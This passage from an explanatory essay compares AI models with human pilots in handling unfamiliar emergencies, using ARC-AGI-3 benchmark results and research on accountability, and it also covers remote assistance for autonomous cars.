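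Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when the test software also preserved its reasoning from one action to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

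Some of the earlier failures came from the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A crew would struggle similarly if its members forgot their diagnosis every time they touched a switch.

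The format of the games also mattered. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of them that keep the logic as close as possible to the originals. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cleared every level of these versions, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that the model had more trouble with the pictures than with discovering the rules, which would be a problem for a machine that has to understand an emergency through a camera.

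The games also leave out much of what makes emergencies hard. Nothing changes until the player acts, some games have an undo key, and a wrong move harms nobody. Models may also have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs that models had been trained on material from the test's two earlier versions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. Marcus expects the model to do best where it can check its answers.

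A system in an aircraft or a car may also have to work without a connection to a data centre. The winner of the competition for offline systems scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's score but far above anything possible in March, so smaller systems are also improving quickly.

People can also divide the work, as Dennis Fitch and the crew of flight 232 did, and a colleague with different experience may question an interpretation of the situation that everyone else has accepted. AI agents can divide the work too, but if they are copies of one model, they are less likely to notice each other's oversights.

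The best models now match or beat an ordinary person at working out an unfamiliar system when there is time to think and mistakes are reversible. No comparable result exists for emergencies where there are only seconds to act, instruments are unreliable and mistakes are irreversible. People have succeeded in such emergencies only occasionally.

### Personal risk and responsibility

Passengers may find it reassuring that airline pilots are on board the aircraft they fly. The argument is that someone who could die, lose a licence or have to face a victim's family will prepare more carefully and take fewer risks. A model has nothing to lose in an emergency. Developers can subtract points for collisions during training, but this only shapes the model's behaviour.

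A 1998 study of automated flight decks supports part of this argument. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt more accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. The study cannot show that accountability caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

Accountability improves judgement only under some conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it instead, and judging them on results can make this worse. Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes.

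Fear of dying is unlikely to help a pilot who has seconds to diagnose a fault, because stress makes it harder to think. It may have helped the same pilot years earlier, by making a dull refresher course seem worth the effort. Personal risk therefore probably gives people an advantage over machines during preparation but a disadvantage during the emergency itself.

With remote assistance, the human helper is in no more personal danger than the machine. The remote assistant whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus was in no physical danger. There is no evidence that this contributed to the mistake, and a calm assistant may judge some situations better than a frightened driver. But an operator cannot assume that a remote assistant will be as careful as a person on board.

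Responsibility also moves to the company. Regulators can fine a developer, order a recall or ban its cars from freeways, and these penalties can affect the design of every copy of its system, whereas disciplining one pilot mainly affects that pilot. But a company may weigh the expected cost of an accident against the cost of preventing it, and decide that preventing a very rare one isn't worth the money. A pilot has a more personal reason to object to inadequate preparation, because the pilot is on board.
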